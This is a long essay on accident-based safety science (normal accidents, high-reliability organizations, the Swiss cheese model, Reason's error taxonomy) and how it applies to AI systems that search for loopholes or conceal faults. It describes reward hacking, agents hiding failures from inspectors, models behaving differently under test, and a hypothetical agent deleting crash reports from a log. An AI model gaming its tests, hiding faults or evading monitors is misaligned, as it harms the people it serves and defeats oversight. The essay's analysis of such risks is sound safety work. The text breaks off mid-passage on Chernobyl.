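# Accident-based reliability theory and systems that search for loopholes or hide their faults

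## How safety science explains accidents, and what changes when a system optimizes

Safety science studies how accidents happen in technical systems and the organizations that run them. It developed around nuclear power, aviation, chemical plants and spaceflight, and it traces most disasters to some mixture of faulty components, human mistakes and unforeseen interactions. High-reliability theory, a related line of research, studies organizations that run hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected. Both deal with unintended harm, and together they form the accident-based framework behind most of the checklists, backup systems and incident reports in dangerous industries.

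AI companies now hear that they should adopt this approach. In October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, announced his resignation in The Atlantic. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he had overseen those reports for 12 launches of the company's most advanced models. He thought that OpenAI could no longer release systems first and strengthen the safeguards when problems emerged. He wanted AI companies to resemble nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*), so that occasional human error would not lead to disaster. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

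Robinson filled in the comparison in an NPR interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. A mechanic who has slept badly may check the wrong box before a flight, he said, and fail-safes keep the slip from becoming a crash. He also talked about the sandbox, the closed environment in which developers keep an AI system, and asked what happens if the system is better at getting out than people are at keeping it in. (Models had in fact left their test environments and broken into outside organizations that summer.)

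The mechanic and the sandbox are different problems. A tired mechanic does not pick the box that will do the most damage, but a system that is good at leaving its container ends up at the container's weak spot. Robinson describes an accident in the first case and something closer to an opponent in the second, and he makes a demand for each in his essay. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he wants companies to rely more on the safety expertise of other fields, and that he wants new science to ensure that more capable models choose safely when nobody is looking.

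### Hazards, faults and failures

A fault is a defect in a component, a program or a procedure. A failure is the event in which something stops doing its job. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses "hazard" to mean a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss but has not yet done so. The space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, shows all three. The fault was in its booster rockets, which had rubber seals that worked badly in the cold. The hazard was a shuttle with those seals standing on the pad on a freezing morning. The failure came when a seal let hot gas through.

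A fault can remain in a machine for years without causing a failure. Kroll and colleagues stress that a loss can also occur when no component has failed. One of their cases is a machine-learning model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. It used the cost of past care as a stand-in for how ill someone was. Black patients spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The software had not broken, but the designers had chosen a measure that did not match what they cared about. They were concerned about bias and still did not notice the mismatch.

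### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that have both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways that the operators cannot see or did not expect. Tight coupling means that one event quickly follows another, leaving little time to stop and think. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually be dealt with later.

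On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent the command to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut. Cooling water drained out through the valve, while another instrument suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, report, citing Perrow, that two pressure gauges also gave conflicting readings, which confused the operators further.

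None of these troubles was remarkable alone. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the design, not because they are frequent. He thought that removing one particular sequence would leave countless others, and he did not expect better management to eliminate them. Williams and Yampolskiy describe the difficulty as a trade-off in which centralizing control makes a system simpler but couples it more tightly, while decentralizing loosens the coupling but adds complexity. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a more recent application to AI, considers Three Mile Island alongside Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It concludes that an organization can comply fully with its safety processes and still produce a catastrophe.

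### High-reliability organizations

Partly in reaction to Perrow, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators went to look at organizations that seemed to escape his conclusion. They studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the findings in 1999 into five principles, which Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, explains for an audience of AI researchers:

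- Preoccupation with failure. The organization assumes that there are ways of failing that it has not yet seen. It studies every known failure and near miss, and it takes a quiet period as a sign that people are not looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify. It employs people with different kinds of training, rotates their jobs and holds frequent adversarial reviews, so that an odd event gets more than one explanation.
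- Sensitivity to operations. A small group always knows the current state of the system, and keeps checking whether the known inputs account for its behaviour or whether other forces might be at work.
- Commitment to resilience. Teams rehearse surprises and practise improvising together.
- Deference to expertise. The person who knows most about a problem decides, whatever their rank, and anyone can halt operations. The 1999 list called this "under-specification of structures". Weick and Sutcliffe later adopted the newer name, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) takes their list in that form as a pattern for software built from several AI models.

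In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis automated defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. The US Navy afterwards adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers, as Dietterich reports from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. Dietterich concludes from this research that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot achieve high reliability. He doubts, for instance, that a police officer in an armed confrontation could ever handle false alarms from a face-recognition body camera.

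### The Swiss cheese model

In the best-known model in the field, by the British psychologist James Reason, each safeguard is a slice of cheese and its weak points are the holes. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up and a hazard passes through.

A current example with an AI slice comes from *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026). Suppose a human inspector catches 80% of hazards and a rather weak AI checker catches 60%. The system as a whole fails only when both miss the same hazard. Multiplying the two rates of missing gives 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the pair misses 8% and the inspector gains 12 percentage points from a mediocre assistant. This is a projection and not a measurement, and the multiplication hides a condition. The full formula is

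P(both miss) = P(human misses) × P(AI misses, given that the human missed).

The second factor equals 0.4 only if the AI does no worse on the hazards the human overlooks than on the rest. If it misses everything the human misses, the pair fails 20% of the time, as often as the human alone.

The holes also move, as staff change, equipment wears and habits slip. Given enough time, they will line up however many slices there are, which seems to support Perrow. But Shrivastava and colleagues, as summarized by Williams and Yampolskiy, think the two schools were mostly arguing about different stretches of time. An inevitable accident has no practical importance if the expected wait is much longer than the life of the plant. High-reliability theory describes the years in which good practice holds. During those years, everyday work slowly moves away from the written procedures, which is called practical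 drift, and the parts of the organization come to depend less closely on one another. When an emergency forces them to act as one tightly coupled system again, they are no longer ready to do so, and a normal accident follows.

Kroll and colleagues consider the Swiss cheese model dated because it treats failure as random. They prefer the systems approach of the engineer Nancy Leveson, which treats safety as a problem of control. But it is still common to stack layers and multiply their failure rates, and Robinson's wish for redundancy follows similar reasoning.

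### Systems that optimize

An optimizing system chooses the actions that score best on some objective from among many possible ones. A chess program does this, and so does an AI agent that has learned by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. A simple thermostat hardly qualifies, since it has two actions and a fixed rule for switching between them.

Loophole-seeking is scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want. AI researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking. The standard example is an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the designers assumed a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent scored very well without finishing the race, by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared.

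This does not imply malice. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that an agent which earns an impossible score by hacking its environment does not know it is breaking a rule, because it is doing what the objective specified. They add that an agent barred from such tricks will always earn a lower reward. That may not always hold, but wherever a trick scores higher than the intended behaviour, selection by score favours the trick.

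Concealment is behaviour that makes a fault or a forbidden action less visible to those who test or monitor the system. The boat concealed nothing, since anyone watching could see it circling. But suppose the designers had deducted points whenever an inspector saw the boat circling. The agent could then have avoided the penalty by racing properly or by circling only when no inspector was watching, and the second option would have scored higher. Concealment can therefore arise without a wish to deceive, when an objective depends on what inspectors see and the system can tell when they are looking.

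Until recently, such cases were rare. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed a public database of 92 AI incidents and found some malicious intent in eight, six of which involved human malice. The other two, in which the AI itself could be seen as malicious, were a video-game AI that exploited a bug to overpower human players and Wikipedia-editing bots that fought over each other's changes. Given those figures, it was reasonable to assume by default that an AI incident was an accident.

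### Five assumptions

The case against carrying the accident-based framework over unchanged starts from five things that its everyday practice takes for granted.

1. Faults do not seek out weak defences. The relief valve at Three Mile Island would have stuck just the same if the control panel had shown its true position. An optimizing system compares many actions and keeps those that pay, so if a gap in the defences leads to a higher score, its search tends to end at the gap, however rarely chance would lead there.

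2. Safeguards fail largely independently. This is what permits anyone to multiply 0.2 by 0.4. A system that selects its actions by score may settle on exactly those that both the inspector and the checker miss, and then the 8% figure no longer describes anything.

3. Visible small failures precede large ones. Preoccupation with failure works because near misses leave traces that people can study. If the system conceals its small failures, or if its developers have trained away only the ones they could see, the record goes quiet while the danger stays.

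4. Tests show how the system behaves in use. A valve on a test rig does not behave better because engineers are watching it. Robinson's essay, as Engadget describes it, raises the possibility that the latest models recognize an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they act as people intend, perform well on it and behave quite differently once live.

5. The adaptive parts of the system are trying to keep it safe. In a power plant the adaptive parts are mainly people, and Kroll and colleagues hold that one should generally assume that they act in good faith and use their best judgement. Dietterich extends the trust to machines. He wants AI systems to watch their own behaviour and that of the human team for anomalies, and to have the power to stop operations when the team grows complacent. That is sensible if the AI serves the same end as the team, and worrying if it has an objective that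 a halt or a false all-clear would serve.

Each assumption lets people infer safety from evidence, for example that next year will be all right because this year was quiet or a test was passed. If an optimizing system breaks the assumption, the evidence can look just as good as before while the conclusion is false. Search and concealment take effect where the safeguards are weak or the evidence is thin, so accident-based practice may err toward overstating the safety of such systems. The size of the error depends on how widely the system searches, what it can learn about its safeguards, and whether it gains anything by getting past them.

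Kroll and colleagues would object to this starting point, because they think it wrong to treat AI as an alien technology for which traditional ideas of safety will not work. They also reject talk of risk "from AI" as distinct from risk in the systems that people build around it. Their list of what goes wrong before disasters already includes easily gamed standards and the active concealment of risk, and they say business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety activities around a new subsystem of the 737 MAX. Safety researchers have studied for decades how people in organizations chase targets and hide bad news. So the dispute is about whether remedies for a company that hides bad news, such as better incentives and independent safety staff, also work on a program that searches for loopholes.

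## Whether harm done by a goal-directed system is an accident or an attack

Safety engineers try to prevent accidents and security engineers try to prevent attacks, and the two professions have largely worked separately. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that nuclear treaty negotiators handled the two subjects separately, and that laws and information-sharing practices then developed differently for each. AI has a similar division. The US National Science Foundation ran a programme on safe learning systems that excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded defences against such attacks. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with a focus on national security and criminal misuse.

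When an AI agent tampers with its own tests, it isn't obvious whether a safety engineer or a security engineer should investigate. The choice matters because a safety engineer will look for the fault that caused the harm, while a security engineer will look for whoever exploited that fault.

### Direction and intent

Safety and security can be separated by the direction of the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), writing as engineers of critical systems such as flight controls, take this approach in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. For them, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of design patterns, describes a safety problem as one where the system under consideration harms people, animals or its surroundings, and a security problem as one where an attacker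 gains unauthorized access to information or software functions. Using direction alone gives some odd results, though. For example, a flood that disables a plant's pumps would be a security problem, although nobody attacked the plant.

The alternative is to classify harm by intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as withstanding intentional attacks. They say a security problem requires something of value, an adversary who wants it, and a weakness the adversary can exploit.

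The difference between an accident and an attack affects how Alice should protect a message m that she sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, S = CRC(m), a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob repeats the computation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows something went wrong. The checksum does not protect against Eve, who changes the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. Against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), which also depends on a secret key k that only she and Bob have.

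Now suppose a learning program runs the line, earning a point for every message Bob accepts and losing a little for every character it carries. It may well learn to replace Alice's letters with very short ones and attach correct checksums. Nobody wishes Alice harm, but the checksum can't detect the replacement, so she needs the secret key.

Some writers distinguish safety from security by both origin and intent. Kriaa (2016), in *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems*, a thesis on industrial control systems, associates safety with accidental risks that originate in the system and security with malicious risks. Neither term then covers the flood, which is accidental but comes from the environment. To clear up such confusion, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, proposed a grid that keeps origin and intent separate.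 It is named after the terms on its axes, system and environment, malicious and accidental. An industry can mark which parts of the grid it means by "safety" and which by "security". The flood is an accidental harm from the environment to the system, whatever the industry calls it. When Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet mapped the definitions used for power grids, nuclear plants and telecommunications, they found inconsistencies and overlaps.

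Safety science often defines safety without mentioning direction or intent. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the dominant definition as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, where harm means damage to human health, property or the environment. Under this definition, a death caused by a hacked drug pump counts just as much as one caused by a broken pump. Fearnley and Habli argue that AI researchers have since stretched "safety" to cover social injustice, human extinction and milder harms to mental wellbeing. The label "AI safety" therefore gives very little information about what caused a problem.

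### Faults with and without malice

In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues published a more detailed scheme in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They wanted to give dependability and security researchers a common vocabulary. Dependability researchers had realized that they were covering only part of the problem by leaving out malicious faults, and security researchers had realized that they had concentrated too much on secrecy.

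Avižienis and colleagues use "error" for a wrong state inside the system that comes between a fault and a failure. They classify faults by eight questions with two answers each, such as whether the fault arises during development or use, whether it lies inside or outside the system, and whether nature or people caused it. That would allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but many make no sense, and they identify 31 likely ones. The number is so much smaller mainly because some questions apply only to faults caused by people. For example, the question of whether a fault was malicious doesn't apply to corrosion, which has no objective.

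Human-made faults are either malicious or nonmalicious. Nonmalicious faults include mistakes, which people don't realize they are making, and bad decisions, as when an operator deliberately breaks a procedure without realizing the damage this may cause. Malicious faults include viruses, hidden trapdoors and attempted intrusions. James Reason similarly separates errors, violations and sabotage.

An intrusion usually needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets an external one do harm. The vulnerability is typically an honest programming mistake, so an attack combines a nonmalicious fault inside the system with a malicious one outside it. Avižienis and colleagues see an obvious similarity to radiation that disturbs a circuit through a gap in its shielding. The difference is that an intruder searches for the gap.

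Learning systems that look for gaps on their own were hardly a practical concern in 2004. The paper comes closest to discussing them when it says that some future challenges will arise unexpectedly, perhaps as emergent properties like those of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### A valve, two agents and an intruder

Imagine four things going wrong at a hospital.

- A valve in the oxygen supply corrodes and sticks.
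- An AI agent writes software for the drug pumps and earns points for every test its code passes. The scoring program has a bug and counts a crashed test as a pass, so the agent writes code that crashes the tests. The log shows every crash, but nobody reads it before the pumps go into use and give wrong doses.
- Another agent does the same and also deletes the crash reports, because runs with a clean log scored higher in training.
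- A human intruder breaks into the network and changes the doses.

| Case | By direction | By intent | Fault class of Avižienis and colleagues | SEMA grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck valve | Safety | Safety | Natural fault | Accidental, system to environment |
| Agent that exploits the bug openly | Depends on where the system ends | Safety, since no person meant harm | The bug is a human mistake; the agent's search for it has no class | Direction unclear; accidental only for want of a better word |
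| Agent that also hides it | Depends on where the system ends | Safety by the developers' intent, though it looks like an attack | Acts like an intruder, without the malice | Direction unclear; neither accidental nor malicious |
| Human intruder | Security | Security | Malicious intrusion attempt | Malicious, environment to system |

The valve case is clearly an accident, and the intruder case clearly begins as an attack. When the pumps then injure patients, Qi and colleagues would describe this as a failure of security that leads to a failure of safety.

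The agents are harder to classify because the answer depends on where the engineers draw the boundary of the system. If they draw it around the agent, its environment includes the test program, the log and the patients, and the agent's harm to them is a safety problem. If they draw it around the test program, the agent is part of the environment and has corrupted the system they wanted to protect, which is a security problem. If they draw it around the whole software department, one part of the system has interfered with another, which is neither a safety problem nor a security problem until a patient gets hurt. Bloomfield and Rushby make "What is the system?" the first question of their analysis and warn that engineers often draw the boundary too narrowly.

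Intent does not settle the matter either, because it is unclear whose intent should count. No person wanted the wrong doses, and Lin and colleagues accordingly place misaligned objectives under safety, as Qi and colleagues do with "rogue" AI. The adversaries that Lin and colleagues list are criminals, hackers, state-sponsored groups and malicious insiders. Yet the deletion of the crash reports was not a slip, since training favoured it because it hid the crashes. Calling the deletion accidental would wrongly suggest chance, and calling it malicious would wrongly suggest a wish to hurt someone. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area between adversarial and ordinary use, but their example is people who provoke chatbots for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay, and those people can be asked what they intended.

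The fault classes only partly describe what happened. The scoring bug resembles what Avižienis and colleagues call a specification fault, where a system does exactly what its description requires and the result is still unacceptable. They add that people may notice such a fault only from its consequences. This fits the agent that openly exploited the bug, but it doesn't account for the search that found the bug. The nearest match for the agent that hid the crashes is their definition of intruders, which covers humans and other systems that try to exceed their authority, alter a service or get at secrets. But the definition also requires malice, and the malice in malicious software usually comes from whoever wrote it.

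They also have a class of unsignaled failures, in which a checking mechanism does not report that the service has gone wrong. Examples include a smoke alarm with a flat battery and a log from which an agent has deleted the crash records. A new battery fixes the alarm, but another log of the same kind would help the hospital little if the agent could edit that one too.

### How AI researchers came to speak of accidents

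An influential use of "accident" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues. As Lin and colleagues recount, the paper focused on preventing accidents in machine-learning systems and treated security against malicious people as a separate but closely related field. Its list of problems included unwanted side effects, unsafe exploration and reward hacking, so loophole-seeking entered this line of research as a type of accident.

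David Krueger, an AI researcher, criticized this vocabulary in early 2023 in a post called *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) He thinks that most of this risk is structural, like climate change, and comes from companies racing each other and teams talking themselves into cutting corners. He argues that "accident" makes the result sound unforeseeable and excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests that someone planned it, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects something in between, where somewhat selfish people accept a risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

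Many of the readers who replied did not think the word "accident" excused anyone. One pointed out that the official commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Another said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. One commenter found the word helpful with newcomers, who kept imagining a murderer with an AI however often he told them he meant an AI that its makers could not control. "Accident" could simply mean an outcome that the people who started the system did not want.

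Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident, and that people who use the word tend to go from calling harm "unintended" to treating it as "unforeseeable". He granted that it was worth saying that misuse is not the only danger, but he objected mainly to dividing all the risk into accidents and misuse. A commenter gave an example that is hard to classify this way, in which someone tries to become dictator with the help of an AI and then loses control of it. The commenter counted this as an accident because the would-be dictator's intentions no longer affect the outcome.

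Krueger has the stronger argument about blame, at least where the word "accident" leads people to stop asking who took the risk. But he and his critics are both arguing about what the developers wanted, what they foresaw and how careful they were. The two agents at the hospital could have had the same well-meaning but careless developers. An engineer choosing safeguards would still want to know that one agent left its crashes in the log and the other deleted them.

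### The case for calling the system an adversary

Perhaps, then, engineers should treat the agent the way security engineers treat an attacker. *AI safety mindset*, a wiki article by Eliezer Yudkowsky last updated in 2017, makes the best-known argument for something close to this. It draws on the security mindset, the habit of asking how a thing could fail rather than how it could work. One of its examples comes from the security writer Bruce Schneier and concerns SmartWater, a liquid that owners paint on their valuables so that they can later prove ownership. Schneier saw that someone could instead paint it on another person's valuables, then call the police and claim to own them.

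Yudkowsky explains the difference from ordinary engineering with a metaphor from mathematical logic. To build a bridge, engineers need to find one design that stands up:

there is a design d such that d works.

To build a secure system, they need a design that survives everything an opponent can think of:

there is a design d such that, for every available attack a, d withstands a.

The second statement is harder to achieve and also harder to confirm, because a design that has survived every attack so far may fall to the next one. Yudkowsky argues that powerful optimization creates the same difficulty without any opponent. If designers predict that a system which maximizes a score U will produce the result r, they are implicitly claiming that

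U(r) > U(r′) for every other result r′ that the system could bring about.

The designers of the boat race believed this about finishing the course, and circling in the lagoon was the r′ they had missed.

Yudkowsky gives a stranger example. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI with the goal of compressing its sensory data better would take up science and art, since both help to find patterns. But the system could score far higher by building devices that encrypt endless strings of zeros, so that the data look random, and then reveal the key. A huge quantity of data would then compress to almost nothing. Whoever found this flaw had searched harder than Schmidhuber for the highest score, without wishing him ill.

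None of this makes the system hostile. Yudkowsky says that an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, though he calls that a large "if". He argues that getting there takes scrutiny similar to what is needed against an attacker. The argument also depends on how strong the search is. His central example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes its reward and would therefore seize control of the reward signal if it could. AIXI cannot run on any real computer, and a system that tries a few hundred variations on a familiar task puts much less strain on its designers. However, systems far weaker than AIXI can still find loopholes, as the boat did with the lagoon.

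### Developers are not in the position of defenders

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, reject the comparison with an attacker. They say that developers choose the system and can inspect and retrain it, which no defender can do to an attacker. A bank, for example, cannot inspect a burglar's brain, test a thousand copies of him in imitation vaults, or change him until he no longer wants to steal.

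This is a serious objection. Defenders face attackers because those attackers want to get in, whereas developers shape an AI system from the start to do the work they want done. It would be strange to assume that a system is hostile if all we know is that its developers trained it to be useful.

But the developers of the hospital's software had all these powers. They chose, scored and retrained the agent, and the retraining taught it to crash the tests. Retraining pushes a system toward whatever the developers measure, including the errors in the measure. Inspection is limited too. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers lack a detailed understanding of how a learned model works. They also complain that the corporate and national frameworks they examined rely on weak forms of assurance, such as red teaming (having people try to make the model misbehave), and on adjusting the model itself,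 which they liken to the fox guarding the henhouse. Where engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, Bloomfield and Rushby want another part of the system to compensate, for instance a verifiable guard that checks the component's behaviour as it runs.

Belrose and Pope could fairly reply that a burglar who fails comes back with a new plan, while a developer who finds the scoring bug can fix it and retrain the agent. That is a good answer for the agent that left its crashes in the log, but a weaker one for the agent that deleted them, because retraining is useful roughly to the extent that developers can see what they need to correct.

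In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose thinking of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which may transform society but remains a tool that people can control. On this view, calling the machine an adversary gives it a role that belongs to the people and companies who deploy it. This view also fits Krueger's worry about blame, since a company whose product has hurt someone might prefer to report the harm as an attack.

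That is a good reason to be careful with the word, but a much weaker reason to leave adversarial methods to others. Banks and power grids are normal technology, and their engineers routinely plan for attacks. Narayanan himself, writing with Qi, argues that managing AI risk needs both safety and security.

### Hostile, or only designed for as if hostile

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims. The first is that the system is hostile, which is a claim about its aims and needs evidence about that particular system. The second is that engineers should design as if it were hostile. This claim is about which precautions are worth taking, and it can be true even if the system means no harm or has no intentions at all.

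Conventional engineers already design for natural hazards, such as very severe earthquakes, without assuming that anyone intends harm. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the "design basis" of a nuclear plant as the worst environmental challenges that the plant has to cope with.

The decision can be put in a simple inequality. Let p be the chance that the system's search reaches a gap that matters, L the loss if it does, r the share of that loss that adversarial design would prevent, and C the cost of such design, including any harm it does to ordinary safety. The extra work is worthwhile if

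p × r × L > C.

If p is 1% and r is 50%, both invented for illustration, the loss must be more than 200 times the cost. Drug pumps may well meet that condition, but a program that sorts holiday photographs probably does not. Hostility affects the inequality only as one of several things that could raise p. Nobody knows p precisely for current AI agents, which is a real weakness, but people who refuse to design for an adversary are also guessing at it.

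Engineers can also avoid having to classify harm as an accident or an attack by judging each safeguard separately against both. Qi and colleagues recommend this for the training and filters that keep language models from producing harmful output, which reduce accidental harm but don't stop determined attackers. A safeguard can be worth having against accidents even if it gives no reason to feel secure against a deliberate search for loopholes, though critics sometimes dismiss the first benefit because attackers can get around the safeguard.

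The hospital still wants the agent's code, so designing as if the agent were hostile means limiting and checking it rather than shutting it out as one would an attacker. Organizations do the same in insider programmes, with employees whom they have no particular reason to suspect. Engineers cannot defend against an opponent with no limits, so they need a threat model, which is a statement of what the opponent wants, knows and can do. For the hospital's agent, the threat model might be that it favours whatever raises its score, has learned how the scoring program treats crashes, and can edit the log. The developers can then use the advantage that Belrose and Pope describe. They can correct the score, study what the agent has learned and take away its permission to edit the log, whereas a bank has little say over what a burglar wants or knows.

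## Errors, violations and sabotage in James Reason's taxonomy

In *Human Error* (1990), James Reason, the psychologist behind the Swiss cheese model, classified people's harmful acts mainly by what the person was trying to do. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose. She may have misread the label, misunderstood the treatment, skipped a check to save time, or wanted to kill the patient. The harm to the patient is the same in each case, but the hospital needs a different measure to prevent a recurrence.

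### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Reason sets out his questions again in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his later book *The Human Contribution* (2008). He first asks whether the person meant to act at all. If not, the event was an involuntary movement and doesn't count as an error. He then asks whether the actions went as planned. If they didn't, the person made a slip, or had a lapse if memory failed. If the actions went as planned but missed the goal, the plan was wrong, which Reason calls a mistake.

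A physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. A nurse who gives a dose late because she forgot it has had a lapse. A junior doctor who gives a kidney patient the standard dose, not knowing that such patients need less, has made a mistake, because he gave the dose he meant to give but that dose was wrong.

Training helps the junior doctor but does little for the physician, who already knows the right dose. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, says slips and lapses are common in familiar work done without much concentration. It recommends training to prevent mistakes, but for slips and lapses it recommends better design, such as equipment that tolerates a wrong button press. Evidence that design matters comes from British studies of trains that passed red signals, which found that a large share of the cases occurred at relatively few signals. Reason attributes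 this to those signals being badly placed or hard to see, rather than to some drivers being especially prone to the error.

### Breaking the rules on purpose

A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule by someone who doesn't want the harm that may follow. Reason describes several types in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, another chapter of *The Human Contribution*.

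Routine violations are habitual shortcuts that people mostly tolerate. Reason's example is a city park where people walking to the station have worn muddy tracks instead of following the architect's paths.

Situational violations happen when people cannot do the job within the rules. British Rail prohibited shunters from standing between wagons while an engine pushed them together. But some couplings were so short that shunters could connect them only at the moment the wagons met and compressed the buffers, so they had to be standing between the wagons. Shunters died this way every year. Reason thinks safety rules often create this conflict, because managers add a prohibition after each accident while the work stays the same, until the rules allow less than the job requires.

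Optimizing violations serve some personal goal besides the task, usually excitement. A driver speeds for fun, or a ship's officer passes close to another vessel to relieve the boredom of a long voyage. "Optimizing" here describes the person's motive, and the officer may have considered only one manoeuvre. An optimizing system is defined by its search through many possible actions, which does not require boredom or a wish for excitement.

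Reason also describes exceptional violations, which occur in circumstances the person has never met before. For example, a pipeline inspector sees his colleague collapse from poisonous gas in a pit. He has been trained to stay out and radio for help, but he jumps in and collapses too.

Breaking a rule can also be the right thing to do. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, emergency procedures sent the crew to the accommodation area, which lay in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who obeyed died, while a group of divers who climbed down instead survived. *Human Error*'s distinction between errors and violations doesn't separate good conduct from bad. People's judgement of a violation depends heavily on its result. According to *Bending the rules* (2016), an account of violations in the oil and gas industry, managers may call a violation "initiative" when it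 succeeds.

Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, describes errors as problems of handling information and violations as problems of motivation. This suggests that organizations should respond to violations by changing what people gain from them. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason reports a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform that gave little support to punishment, the obvious way to do this. A model based on supervision and punishment accounted for 20% of the variation in how much people violated rules. A model with four other factors accounted for 64%, and combining the two raised the figure only to 67%. The four factors were whether people expected to violate rules, whether they saw a better way to work, how competent they felt, and how well someone had planned the job. The comparison slightly favors the second model, since it isn't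 very surprising that people who expect to break rules go on to break them. Still, Reason sensibly recommends procedures that describe the quickest workable way to do the job, so that people have less reason to depart from them.

Sabotage is a violation by someone who intends the damage. Reason includes it in his taxonomy, with cases from railway vandalism to terrorism, but puts most of it outside the scope of his book. *Bending the rules* also leaves it out. Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, explains in *Human factors* that sabotage doesn't count as human error because the action achieved what the saboteur wanted. The regulator recommends an investigation followed by discipline. Giving sabotage little attention is reasonable for the manager of an ordinary plant, because shortcuts happen every day and sabotage is rare. But it leaves the least advice for the part of the taxonomy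 closest to a system that deliberately does damage.

### The culpability decision tree

In 1997 Reason turned the taxonomy into a decision tree for judging whether a company should blame someone for an unsafe act. Investigators apply the tree separately to each unsafe act that contributed to an accident. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) reproduces the tree. This guide came from the Global Aviation Information Network, a programme in which airlines and governments shared safety information.

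1. They ask whether the person intended the action and also its consequences. If both, the act may be sabotage, and the case probably goes to someone outside the company.
2. They ask whether the person had taken an unauthorized substance. A medical reason reduces the blame.
3. They ask whether the person knowingly violated a safe operating procedure. If so, they check whether the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. Breaking a good procedure may be reckless, but a bad one points to a violation that the system induced.
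4. If the person did not knowingly break a rule, they apply the substitution test: could a well-motivated colleague with similar skills and qualifications have made the same error in the same circumstances? If not, they look for gaps in training, selection or experience before they consider negligence.
5. If the person passes that test, they look for a history of unsafe acts. Someone with such a history may need training or counselling, but the error is still blameless.

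The substitution test works against hindsight because investigators can ask the person's peers whether they would have done the same, given how events looked at the time. If the peers say they probably would have, blaming the individual achieves nothing, since the next person in the job will do it too.

Reason estimates in the foreword that only around 10% of the actions behind bad events are culpable, so staff can report most of their errors without fear. That is the main reason for having the tree, which helps keep the trust of people who might otherwise hide things. Its first step separates out sabotage.

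### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. Engineers wanted to find out whether a slowing turbine could power the emergency cooling pumps for the two or three minutes before the diesel generators took over. Before the test, reactor power fell much too low, which Reason attributes to an operator's slip. The staff couldn't raise it back to the planned 700 megawatts, so they ran the test at 200, with nearly all the control rods withdrawn from the core.

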